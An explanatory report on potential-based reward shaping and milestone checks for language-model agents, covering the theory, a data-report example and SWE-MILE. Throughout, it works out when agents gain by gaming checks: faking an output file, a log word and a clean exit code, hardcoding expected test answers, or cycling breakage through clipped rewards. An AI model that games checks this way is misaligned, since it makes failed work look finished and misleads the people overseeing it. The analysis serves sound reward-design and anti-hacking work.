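# False Milestones in Shaped Rewards for Language-Model Agents: When a Progress Check Tests a Surface Sign

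## What is a milestone check, and what does it read?

A milestone check is a program, or sometimes a second model, that decides whether an agent has reached an intermediate point in a task. The agents in this report are language models that run commands, edit files or click through web pages, and receive the results as text. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a numerical reward strengthens whatever it did in the better attempts. A single reward at the end of a long task gives little guidance, so developers add smaller rewards for milestones along the way. The code that recognises a milestone often tests something easy to detect, such as whether a file exists or a word appears in a log.

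### Training on a long task

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent receives a goal and a first observation, writes some reasoning, and then writes an action, such as a tool call or a piece of code. The environment executes the action and returns the next observation. This repeats until the attempt ends, and the agent receives a reward only then. One complete attempt is a *rollout* (also called a trajectory or episode). The reward at its end, for completing the whole task, is the *outcome reward*.

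*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps several more terms from the general theory of reinforcement learning onto language models. The *state* is the situation in which the agent acts. For a model that only writes, this is the text so far; for an agent working on a computer, it also includes the files on the disk. The *policy* is the model itself, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. The *return* from some step is the sum of the rewards that follow it, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. With one outcome reward at the end, the return is then the same from every step of the rollout, so it does not distinguish the command that solved the problem from those that did not matter.

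An agent may issue many such commands. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions earned a result), reports that agent rollouts take from 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one set-up on a software-repair benchmark in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful software rollout may include pointless searching and may break working code for a while, whereas a failed one may have found the bug and half repaired it. The final test gives every action in the successful rollout the same credit and every action in the failed one the same blame.

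A further difficulty is that most current pipelines train with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares rollouts only with each other. The trainer samples a group of G rollouts of the same task and computes an *advantage* for each: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If every rollout fails, every reward equals the mean, all advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model solves a task with probability p, this happens in a share (1 − p)^G of groups. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that, for groups of eight, the share is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. They put the success rate of an untrained open model on their long tasks at roughly one in ten or lower.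 A group with a single success is only a little better, because the seven failures all receive the same negative advantage, however much of the task each completed.

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Between 39% and 47% of rollouts completed at least one subgoal but failed the chore, and so scored the same zero as rollouts that had achieved nothing. They also compared actions taken in identical states in different rollouts. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions had a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative one in another, depending on what happened afterwards. The model is small and the chores are short (a "long" one takes more than seven steps even by the shortest route), so the exact percentages may not carry over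 to an agent that works for hours. But even within that range, the model did worse on longer chores when trained on the outcome reward alone, succeeding on 76.7% of the short ones and 53.5% of the long ones.

### Milestones and potentials

A *milestone* is an intermediate condition of the task that marks real progress, such as a fault located or a table loaded correctly. Cui and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any observable step forward or back. The narrower sense is more useful here because it lets us ask whether the condition really holds.

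Milestones can help distinguish rollouts that earn the same outcome reward. In one group from Hu and colleagues, the task was to rebuild a data warehouse from damaged retail records, and all eight rollouts earned an outcome reward of 0. Two submitted an incomplete warehouse, five ran out of context (the limited amount of text the model can work with at once), and one built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. A progress score, which compared the agent's files with a known correct version after every turn, differed among these rollouts, so the model could still learn from them.

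To turn progress into reward, one assigns to each state s a number Φ(s), the *potential*, that expresses how far along the task is. *Potential-based shaping* then replaces the reward r for a step from state s to state s′ by

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, the agent receives the discounted potential after the step minus the potential before it, in addition to its usual reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes the potential as a topography laid over the states. The agent gains reward when it moves uphill, loses it when it moves downhill, and has no net gain when it returns to its starting point. This last property guards against a well-known kind of failure. Yang and colleagues recall an agent in a boat-racing game that earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled one small area, collecting the same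 items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and proved that, under standard conditions, it does not change which policies are best. This holds partly because the intermediate potentials cancel when one sums the shaping rewards over a whole rollout.

The potential can be any function of the state at all, and the formula is silent on where its values come from. For a language-model agent they usually come from milestone checks. What training uses is therefore a *measured potential*, Φ̂, which equals the true potential plus an error ε, and ε is whatever the checks got wrong. (Wang and colleagues write Φ for their milestone detector, a function that returns 1 when a step completes a subgoal. Here Φ always means the potential.)

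### Reward machines

Some tasks need a memory of what has already happened. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply one in the form of a *reward machine*, a finite-state automaton that runs alongside the environment. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, and usually one or more terminal states. At each step it takes in the set of named events that are true at that moment, moves to the next state according to a fixed transition rule, and pays the reward attached to that transition. (In the general definition the machine puts out a whole reward function at each step; the simple version, which pays a number, is enough here.)

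Their standard example is a robot in an office that must fetch coffee and bring it to a desk. Without the decorations that the robot must avoid in the original, three states suffice:

- u₀, no coffee yet. The event "coffee" leads to u₁ and pays 0.
- u₁, coffee in hand. The event "office" leads to u₂ and pays 1.
- u₂, coffee delivered. The task ends.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, trace a run through a machine of this kind. The robot starts beside the coffee machine, steps onto its square, steps back, and walks down two squares to the office. The events at these five positions are none, "coffee", none, none and "office". The three-state machine starts in u₀, moves to u₁ at the coffee, stays there until the office, and then moves to u₂ and gives a reward of 1. A robot that walks straight to the office ends on the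 same square but earns no reward, because the machine is still in u₀.

The machine receives events from a separate component, the *labelling function*, and has no access to the grid itself. The labelling function takes the state before a step, the action and the state after it, and returns the set of events that occurred. Milestone checks play this role in the training of language-model agents. If the labelling function returns "coffee" while the cup is empty, the machine moves to u₁ and stays there, as it would for a full cup. A milestone that stays credited once its check has fired is a *latched milestone*. Most work on reward machines assumes a perfect labelling function. Parac and colleagues reject this assumption because real detectors are noisy.

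### Signs and milestones

A *surface check* is a milestone check that tests for a sign that usually accompanies the milestone, rather than for the milestone itself. It gives a *false positive* when it registers a milestone the agent has not reached, and a *false negative* when it misses one the agent has reached.

Whether a check is exact or superficial depends on the milestone it stands for, so one cannot tell from the code alone. If the milestone is "the agent has created a file with this name", a test for the file's existence is exact. If the milestone is "the agent has written the report", the same test detects only a surface sign of it.

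Checks also differ in how directly they measure progress on the task. The crudest give credit if the agent made a well-formed tool call or if the tool ran without an error. Cui and colleagues criticise such rewards for measuring whether the agent follows the protocol more than whether it makes progress. Their own system scores what the agent gets back. A command to open a relevant file earns nothing if the result is "file not found"; the file counts 0.2 if its path appears in search results and 1.0 once its contents have appeared in the agent's context. This is still only a sign of progress, since the agent may not use a file it has opened. A second score in the same system is more direct. It runs the project's tests after every change to the code, counts the repaired faults, and subtracts a penalty for anything newly broken. Hu and colleagues compare the agent's output with a hidden answer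 key.

These deeper checks take extra work. Cui and colleagues run a second copy of each agent's environment so that the tests don't slow the agent down, and Hu and colleagues construct every task backwards from a known solution. Without this kind of setup, a test for a file or a word still takes only one line of code. Even that line deserves scrutiny, because Yang and colleagues warn that every added shaping reward gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

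### The running example: a data report

Suppose an agent has a folder with six months of sales records, some of them duplicated or incomplete. It must write and run a script that cleans the records and reports the revenue for each month. A hidden test compares the report with the correct figures and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. In this example, the hidden test is always right, so every error comes from the milestone checks. Each of the three milestone checks gives a reward of 0.1 when its condition is met. The third checks the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends; by convention, 0 means that no error occurred.

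| Check | Milestone behind it | One way it can fire without the work |
|---|---|---|
| The output file exists | The agent has written the report | The script opens the file for writing, crashes on the first record and leaves an empty file |
| The log contains "completed" | The script has cleaned all the records | The log holds the line "0 of 6 months completed" |
| The script exits with code 0 | The whole computation has succeeded | The script catches every error, prints a warning and ends normally |

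Careless code produces all of these by accident, but an agent can also produce them on purpose with a three-line script that creates an empty file, writes "completed" to the log and stops. That rollout earns 0.3, while a correct report that triggers all three checks earns 1.3. The rollout's true potential is 0 and its measured potential is 0.3, so the error ε is 0.3.

Another agent's script cleans all six months correctly but crashes before writing anything to the log or the output file. The agent has reached the second milestone, so its true potential is 0.1. No check fires, so the measured potential is 0 and ε is −0.1. The checks therefore rank this script below the empty one, even though it did most of the work.

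A check's accuracy is how often its verdict agrees with the milestone, which anyone can estimate by reading a sample of rollouts. Accuracy alone doesn't settle whether the check's errors change which behaviour gets the most reward. Suppose the logging software writes "set-up completed" before the agent's first action. The log check then fires in every rollout, including all the failures, so it is useless for detecting the milestone. But it adds the same 0.1 to every reward in the group, and therefore to the mean, so no advantage changes. Now suppose the file check gave the right verdict in 999 of the first 1,000 rollouts, and in the remaining one the agent had made an empty file with a single short command. This check is highly accurate, but the agent can repeat that command in any later rollout, and in a group where every other rollout scores zero, training will reinforce making the empty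 file.

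## Does shaping theory need the milestone checks to be right?

The invariance theorem holds whether or not the checks are accurate, as long as the potential is zero in the state where the rollout ends. The running example breaks this condition because the agent keeps its milestone credit after the last step, so faking the milestones can score higher than working on the report.

### The theorem and its proof

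A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy. Q* is the Q-value under optimal behaviour, and an optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q*. Ng and colleagues proved that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, adding the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) does not change which policies are optimal.

The proof takes only a few lines. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the immediate reward R and the value of the best action afterwards:

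Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

The expectation E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and both add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

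Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, the potential-based form is the only addition that is safe for every task. Any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal, and the designer needs to know more about the task to rule this out. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

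Summing the shaping rewards over a rollout shows the same thing more directly. Suppose a rollout has three steps and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

Both s₁ and s₂ appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. For a rollout of T steps, the total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

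This cancelling is called *telescoping*. It fixes the total shaping reward, but not the reward for each step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but the agent can't raise its total return by going around the loop again.

### A wrong potential leaves the optimum alone

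Neither derivation depends on what Φ means. Both still hold if Φ is replaced with the measured potential Φ̂, errors included, because Φ̂ is also a function of the state. If the file check credits an empty file with 0.1, the agent gains 0.1 when it creates the file and loses 0.1 when the rollout ends. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) likewise concludes that errors in a potential built with the help of a vision language model do not change the ordering of policies.

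Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, tested this with potentials that carried no useful information. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. In one condition, each state received a fresh random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the agent's distance from the goal, which on average rewarded moving away. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 attempts each, the agents learned the 41-step route in both conditions, as did agents without shaping. They took longer to learn it, and the uniformly random potential slowed them most. (The potential that favoured moving away did less harm because in parts of this maze the right route does lead away from the goal.)

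The accuracy of the milestone checks affects how fast the agent learns. According to Ng and colleagues, the ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives the best return the agent can expect from each state. With Φ = V*, the remaining value of every state is zero, so the agent can recognise a good action without learning about what follows it. They approximated V* in two grid worlds. In one, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had already collected, which makes it a milestone potential in the sense used here. The flag count was always right, and shaping substantially shortened learning.

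### The final potential must be zero

The telescoped sum still contains Φ(s_T), the *final potential*. Every rollout of a task starts in the same state, so Φ(s₀) cannot change which behaviour earns more reward, but the final state depends on what the agent did.

The original theorem avoids this problem through its assumptions. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that the theorem covers two kinds of task. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks γ^T Φ(s_T) to zero. In a task with a single absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave, every rollout ends in that state, so the final potential is constant. Rollouts of language-model agents fit neither case because they end in different states, such as with a correct report, with an empty file, or in the middle of a broken script when the context runs out.

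*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the theorem fails for this reason. From a start state with potential 0, one action leads to a final state with reward 0 and potential 1,000. The other leads to a final state with reward 100 and potential 10. The second action is better, but with shaping the return is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The worse action has the higher shaped return whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

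Grześ (2017) fixes this by setting Φ(s_T) = 0 in whatever state the rollout stops and giving the last step's shaping reward as usual. That reward cancels any potential the agent has built up, or makes up for any it has lost. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but he explains in the 2017 paper that this fails because the two next-to-last states can also have unequal potentials, which moves the problem back a step.

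This also applies to rollouts that a time limit cuts short. A state can have its ordinary potential in a rollout that continues and a potential of zero in one that stops there. Grześ allows one exception, a nonzero final potential that is the same in all final states.

Discounting relaxes the requirement only when rollouts are long and γ is well below 1. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies shaping for navigation with a 324-step time limit and bounds the leftover term by γ³²⁴ times the largest potential. That factor is about 0.04 at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, it is 1 however long the rollout lasts.

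*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for language-model agents. The learner controls the harness, which is the software around a model whose weights do not change. Rollouts have a fixed maximum length, γ is 1, and the final potential is zero. Under these conditions, the expected shaped return for every policy equals the expected quality of the final result minus a constant that depends only on the start. However, the experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and rewarded only the final result, so they do not test how shaping performs in practice.

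### What a kept potential pays for

Suppose that γ is 1 and the designer keeps the final potential instead of zeroing it. With Φ̂ = Φ + ε, the return of a rollout is

outcome reward + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)] + [ε(s_T) − ε(s₀)].

The errors in between have cancelled along with the rest of the potential. If an agent creates an empty file early on and later writes the correct report into it, the file check is wrong for a while, but ε is back at zero by the end and the mistake pays nothing. The error at the start, ε(s₀), is the same in every rollout. That leaves ε(s_T), the error in the final state. When it is positive, it is reward for progress that never happened. (The intermediate errors cancel only if the checks run afresh at every step. A latched milestone carries an early error through to the end.)

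The first bracket changes the objective even when every check is right. An agent that has really cleaned the data but not written the report now earns something, while the outcome reward alone would give it nothing. Many designers want this. Hu and colleagues deliberately give up invariance because a reward that gives no credit for partial progress would not serve their purpose. They keep a weaker guarantee that any passing rollout outscores any failing one, since the potential reaches 1 exactly when the final test passes.

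That guarantee concerns single rollouts, but training maximises an average over many. Suppose a cautious policy always reaches a potential of 0.5 but never passes the test, while a bold one passes in 30% of rollouts and earns nothing in the rest. Every successful rollout of the bold policy scores higher than any rollout of the cautious one. But the cautious policy averages 0.5 and the bold one 0.3, so the kept potential favours the policy that never finishes the task. Partial credit causes this problem even when the checks are perfect, and false positives are an additional problem.

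### When faking pays: the data report again

The data-report example has a kept potential, Φ̂, which starts at zero and equals 0.1 times the number of checks that have fired. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn about such bonuses. Giving the bonus only once per milestone stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which rollouts score higher.

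An agent that runs the three-line script in every rollout earns 0.3 each time.

A second agent works honestly. It succeeds with probability p and then earns 1.3. When it fails, assume that it leaves one real milestone behind, worth 0.1. Its expected reward is

1.3p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 1.2p.

The two are equal when 0.1 + 1.2p = 0.3, or p = 1/6. Below that success rate, the agent earns more by giving up on the report and faking the checks.

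The agent can do better than either policy by trying honestly and faking the remaining checks whenever it fails. It then earns 1.3 with probability p and 0.3 otherwise, or 0.3 + p on average. This is more than the honest policy earns at every p below 1, and more than pure faking earns at every p above 0.

| Chance of success p | Fake only | Honest only | Honest, then fake on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
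| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1/6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 1.20 |

Hu and colleagues give a rate of one in ten or lower for an untrained model. An agent that starts training at that rate would be below the break-even point here, although their tasks and checks differ from these.

The agent can follow the combined policy without knowing whether its report is right. It can end every rollout by creating the output file if none exists, adding "completed" to the log and making the script exit with code 0. These steps don't damage a correct report, and the policy passes the hidden test exactly as often as the honest one. A developer who watches only the success rate would therefore not notice that failed rollouts now look finished.

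More generally, let m be the credit for faking all the checks and h the credit that an honest failure leaves behind. Faking wins below

p = (m − h) / (1 + m − h).

The break-even point therefore depends on the gap between fake and honest partial credit. If each check gave 0.01 instead of 0.1, the gap would be 0.02 and the break-even point would fall to about 2%. If each gave 0.3, the gap would be 0.6 and faking would score higher at any success rate below 37.5%. Smaller bonuses reduce the incentive to abandon the task, but faking after a failure still adds (m − h)(1 − p) to the expected reward. This gain stays positive as long as the agent sometimes fails and faking yields more partial credit than an honest failure.

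Setting the final potential to zero changes all these results. The last step then subtracts whatever reward the checks have added, so pure faking earns 0 and honest work earns p, with or without faking afterward. The checks are as easy to fool as before, but fooling them no longer affects the total reward. An agent that already fakes after a failure therefore gets no signal to stop.

### A wrong first guess

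A wrong potential cannot change the optimal policy, but it can change how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora describes this effect exactly for Q-learning, a method in which the agent stores an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, the agent moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Suppose two such learners go through the same sequence of experiences. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). At the first step, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's correction. The second learner's correction contains the same two terms, with γΦ(s′) coming from its higher estimate for the next state and −Φ(s) from its higher estimate for the current one. The corrections are therefore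 equal, and by induction they stay equal throughout training. The two sets of estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any learner that chooses actions by the differences between their values, as nearly all do, will then behave identically in both cases.

A potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. If a check reports a milestone that the agent has not reached, the guess for that state is too high. The agent goes there, doesn't find the reward it expected, and lowers the estimate. A false negative makes the guess too low, which can be harder to correct because the agent may seldom visit a state it undervalues. Wiewiora cites results on tasks where the agent must first find a goal. The search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial values are below the optimal ones, but takes only polynomial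 time if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

This equivalence does not carry over directly to GRPO, which stores no Q-values. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, each rollout's total is its outcome reward minus the same Φ(s₀), and this constant disappears when the trainer subtracts the group's mean. Shaping then has no effect unless the trainer also credits individual steps. Even with a perfect potential, a group of eight failures still gives the model no training signal. Developers who want a signal from failed rollouts are therefore tempted to keep the final potential, but then any error in that potential stays in the total reward.

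For learners that do respond to individual steps, a zero final potential can give a harmful step a large shaping reward. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes a grid with lava, where entering the lava ends the rollout. The potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Since the potential jumps to zero when the rollout ends, an agent that steps into lava halfway to the goal receives a shaping reward of 0.5. The best ordinary step forward from there earns about 0.12. Over the whole rollout, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the invariance theorem holds. But the agent has to learn from the task reward that the step with the largest shaping reward was fatal.

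The same can happen with milestone checks if the designer counts missing milestones instead of completed ones. In the data-report example, the potential would then start at −0.3, and an agent that quit immediately would receive 0.3 for its only step. Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state does not change which policies are optimal, but at γ = 1 it subtracts the whole constant from the last step's shaping reward.

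### Potentials that remember or change

A milestone potential often depends on the past as well as the current situation. For example, the files on the disk may not show whether the agent has ever run the tests. The simplest remedy is to include the past in the state. Ng and colleagues did this in the flag task, where the state recorded which flags the agent had collected. A reward machine does the same with its own finite set of states. For a language-model agent, the transcript of the rollout already contains much of the history.

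Forbes and colleagues prove a more general result for potentials that depend on anything at all, including the whole history of training. Write Φ_t for the potential at step t and N for the step at which the rollout ends. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the expected value of

γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t

does not depend on the action the agent takes at step t, for every t before the end. A potential that reads only the past meets this condition once the designer sets Φ_N to zero, because the next action cannot alter the past. A potential that depends on the action the agent is about to take may violate it. Zeroing Φ_N is sufficient but not strictly necessary, since the two terms may each depend on the action in ways that cancel. Forbes and colleagues claim protection from reward hacking only for an agent that has converged to an optimal policy, and an agent in the middle of training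 has not.

The potential of a state may also change over time, for example because the developer revises a check or trains the model that acts as judge. Devlin and Kudenko show that invariance survives if the shaping reward has the form

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The trainer has to subtract the value that the state had on arrival, even if the check would now give a different one. Otherwise, the terms no longer cancel. Suppose a model acting as judge scores a state at 0.4 when the agent arrives and at 0.1 when the trainer asks again as the agent leaves. The agent gains 0.4 and gives back only 0.1, so it keeps 0.3 that has nothing to do with its progress. Purely random differences of this kind average out, but an agent that finds states whose score regularly drops on the second reading could collect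 the difference repeatedly. Storing the first score prevents this.

With that precaution, the potential does not have to converge before the agent does. The random potentials in the maze never converged, and the agents still found the shortest route. Those experiments also avoided the problem with final states. The potential that favoured moving away was always zero at the goal, because the distance there is zero, and the uniformly random potential had the same average at the goal whichever route the agent took.

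*Length Value Model* (2026) is more cautious. It recommends that a model that predicts the remaining length of a language model's output, and can serve as a potential, be trained beforehand and then left fixed. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, so its guarantee doesn't directly apply to one that changes along with the policy, but Devlin and Kudenko's version covers that case. Wiewiora's equivalence does fail for a changing potential, because initial Q-values cannot reflect later revisions. A check that the developer corrects halfway through training keeps redirecting the agent's exploration, whereas a fixed check, right or wrong, is equivalent to a single initial guess at the Q-values.

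## Which reward designs let a false milestone pay, and how much?

If a reward follows the shaping formula exactly and the final potential is zero, a false milestone adds nothing to a rollout's total reward. Designers of rewards for language-model agents usually drop at least one of these conditions, and often say so. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns web agents, argues that nobody knows the true potential in a large environment, so practical methods give up the shaping guarantee to make learning easier. An inaccurate potential would not by itself break that guarantee. When the conditions don't hold, the effect of a false milestone depends on whether later rewards cancel the credit, which actions receive it, and how the trainer compares rollouts.

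### Credit that the agent keeps

Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential in their reward. A rollout earns 1 for passing the final test, plus 0.25 times the potential of its final state. A failed rollout that faked nearly all the progress would earn close to 0.25, against 1.25 for a rollout that passes. By the break-even formula from the data-report example, faking would earn more on average than honest work if honest attempts succeed less than 20% of the time (0.25/1.25) and earn no partial credit when they fail. Hu and colleagues therefore depend on checks that are hard to fake. They admit a task to their training set only if 14 attempts to game its progress score all earn zero.

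With a kept potential, a check that is rerun at every step causes a false reward only if it is wrong at the end of the rollout, but a latched check, which stays passed once it has passed, causes one if it is wrong at any step. Suppose a check has a 1% chance of firing falsely at each step, independently of the other steps, even when the agent isn't trying to exploit it. In a 64-step rollout, the rerun check would give a false reward 1% of the time, and the latched check would give one 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴).

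A latched check also keeps rewarding real milestones that the agent later undoes. If an agent cleans the sales records and then overwrites them with the raw data, it still keeps the credit for cleaning them.

A one-time bonus has the same effect as a latched check with a kept potential, since the agent receives the amount once and never returns it. Repeatable bonuses are more dangerous. Wang and colleagues point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a bonus at every step can favour longer rollouts or a delayed ending. The table shows the reward that the file check from the data report would give for an empty file created at step 5 of a 64-step rollout, with γ = 1 (own calculation).

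| Reward rule | File left in place | File deleted at step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential, set to zero at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Potential kept, check runs afresh | 0.1 | 0 |
| Potential kept with a latched check, or a one-time bonus | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bonus of 0.1 at every step while the file exists | 6.0 | 1.0 |

In the last row, leaving an empty file in place earns six times the reward for a correct report. The one-time rules limit the reward for the empty file to 0.1, but an agent that later writes the real report into the file earns nothing more from this check, because it has already received the credit.

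### SWE-MILE's two potentials

SWE-MILE (Cui and colleagues, September 2026) combines several of these departures from the theorem. They train one model to resolve reported issues in existing code and a larger one to write whole repositories from a specification. They use two potentials for issue resolution.

The *navigation potential* measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. The relevant files are those named in the training data's annotations or changed by a reference solution. The potential is the average exposure of these files (0.2 for a listed path, 1 for visible contents). The system keeps the highest exposure each file has reached, so the potential latches, meaning it can never fall.

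The *verification potential* depends on the tests that decide the final outcome:

Φ_veri = p − 0.1 · [b > 0] − 0.5b.

Here p is the share of target tests that the agent has repaired, and b is the share of previously passing tests that now fail. The bracket equals 1 if any test has broken and 0 otherwise. Suppose an edit repairs two of four target tests and breaks one of 200 previously passing tests. The potential is then 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.0025 = 0.3975. Without the fixed penalty of 0.1, one broken test in a suite of hundreds would barely lower the potential.

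The total potential is 0.05 times the navigation potential plus 0.2 times the verification potential, so complete success is worth 0.25. The process reward for a step, r_t, is the change in this total. There is no final subtraction to return the total to zero.

Cui and colleagues then pass some of each reward back to earlier actions, because a correct edit often depends on an earlier search. Apart from a small penalty for badly formatted tool calls, the credit for step t is

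C_t = r_t + λ(γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …),

with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. An action thus receives its own reward in full, 18% of the next step's reward, 16.2% of the one after that, and so on. The trainer adds this credit to an outcome advantage, which is the rollout's outcome reward minus the average outcome reward of the other 15 rollouts of the same task.

The method improved results in their experiments. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the model solved 53.6% before training and 63.8% after training with SWE-MILE. Cui and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the system removed:

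| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% |
| Without navigation potential | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| Without backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Without verification potential | 60.7% | 35.8% |
| Without any milestone credit | 59.4% | 34.7% |

The verification potential contributed more than the navigation potential on both benchmarks, which fits with tests measuring progress more directly than file exposure does. But the differences are modest, and Cui and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, which tends to raise every version's score. None of these comparisons measures how often the agent earned credit without making progress.

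### Do potential differences prevent reward hacking?

Cui and colleagues claim that "process rewards based on potential differences naturally prevent reward hacking." They argue that an agent gains no reward by reopening a file, because the file's exposure is already at its maximum, and that an agent that breaks working code in order to repair it first loses reward for the damage.

Both arguments concern collecting the same reward repeatedly, and for issue resolution they are sound. They do not cover an agent that collects a reward once without doing the work it is meant to reward. An agent that opens every relevant file earns the full 0.05 even if it never uses what it read. If the paths of those files only appear in search results, the agent earns 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The agent does not know which files are relevant, but a broad search can list many paths at once. Because the system scores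 whole files and not particular lines, reading a short excerpt of a file probably counts as full exposure.

These amounts are small, and an honest agent usually earns them too, because it has to read the relevant files before it can repair them. An agent that fakes navigation therefore gains almost nothing over one that tries honestly and fails. Training is more likely to encourage the agent to open more files than it needs. Cui and colleagues found no sign of this in the overall length of rollouts. The full system averaged 81.8 turns on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 87.3 without the navigation potential.

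The outcome advantage limits the effect further. Before training, Cui and colleagues discard every issue-resolution group in which all 16 rollouts fail or all succeed. In the remaining groups, a failed rollout has an outcome advantage of −s/15, where s is the number of successes. This is closest to zero when only one rollout succeeds, which gives each failed rollout −0.067. Even if an agent in one of these failed rollouts opens all the relevant files in one step, that step's advantage is still negative, at −0.067 + 0.05 = −0.017. Navigation credit can therefore shrink the negative advantage of a step in a failed rollout, but it cannot make it positive.

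False progress on the tests can receive a positive advantage. Suppose an agent writes code that recognises the inputs of half the target tests and returns the expected answers. The step receives 0.1 from the verification potential, so its advantage is about +0.033 in a group with a single success. With two successes in the group, the agent would have to fake more than two thirds of the target tests in one step to get a positive advantage, and with three or more, even faking all of them would not be enough (own calculation, without backward credit). Code that faked all the target tests without breaking others would also pass the final test, because the verification potential and the final test use the same test suite.

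### Clipping the differences

For whole-repository generation, Cui and colleagues switch off the navigation potential and count passing tests directly. A repository may have thousands of tests, and a single edit can change the results of many at once. To keep such jumps from dominating training, they clip the change at each step to between −6 and +3, then multiply it by 0.1. They allow larger losses than gains to keep a stronger penalty for regressions.

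Clipping breaks the cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe. If an agent breaks 12 tests in one step, the clipped loss is 6. If it then repairs them three at a time, it gains 3 in each of four steps, or 12 in total. The repository is back where it began, but the agent has a net gain of 6 before weighting and 0.6 after (own calculation). In general, breaking n tests at once and repairing them in small batches gains n − 6 before weighting if n exceeds 6, and nothing otherwise. Cui and colleagues report no trained agent that did this.

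The agent faces two obstacles to learning this cycle. First, the trainer gives credit to individual actions, and the action that breaks the tests receives −0.6 for the damage and only about 0.19 in backward credit from the repairs. Its process credit is therefore about −0.41, which discourages the agent from starting the cycle. Second, Cui and colleagues merge consecutive edits that change the same set of files and run the tests only after the last one. If all five edits in the cycle change the same files, the system may register no change, so the agent would have to spread the edits over different files.

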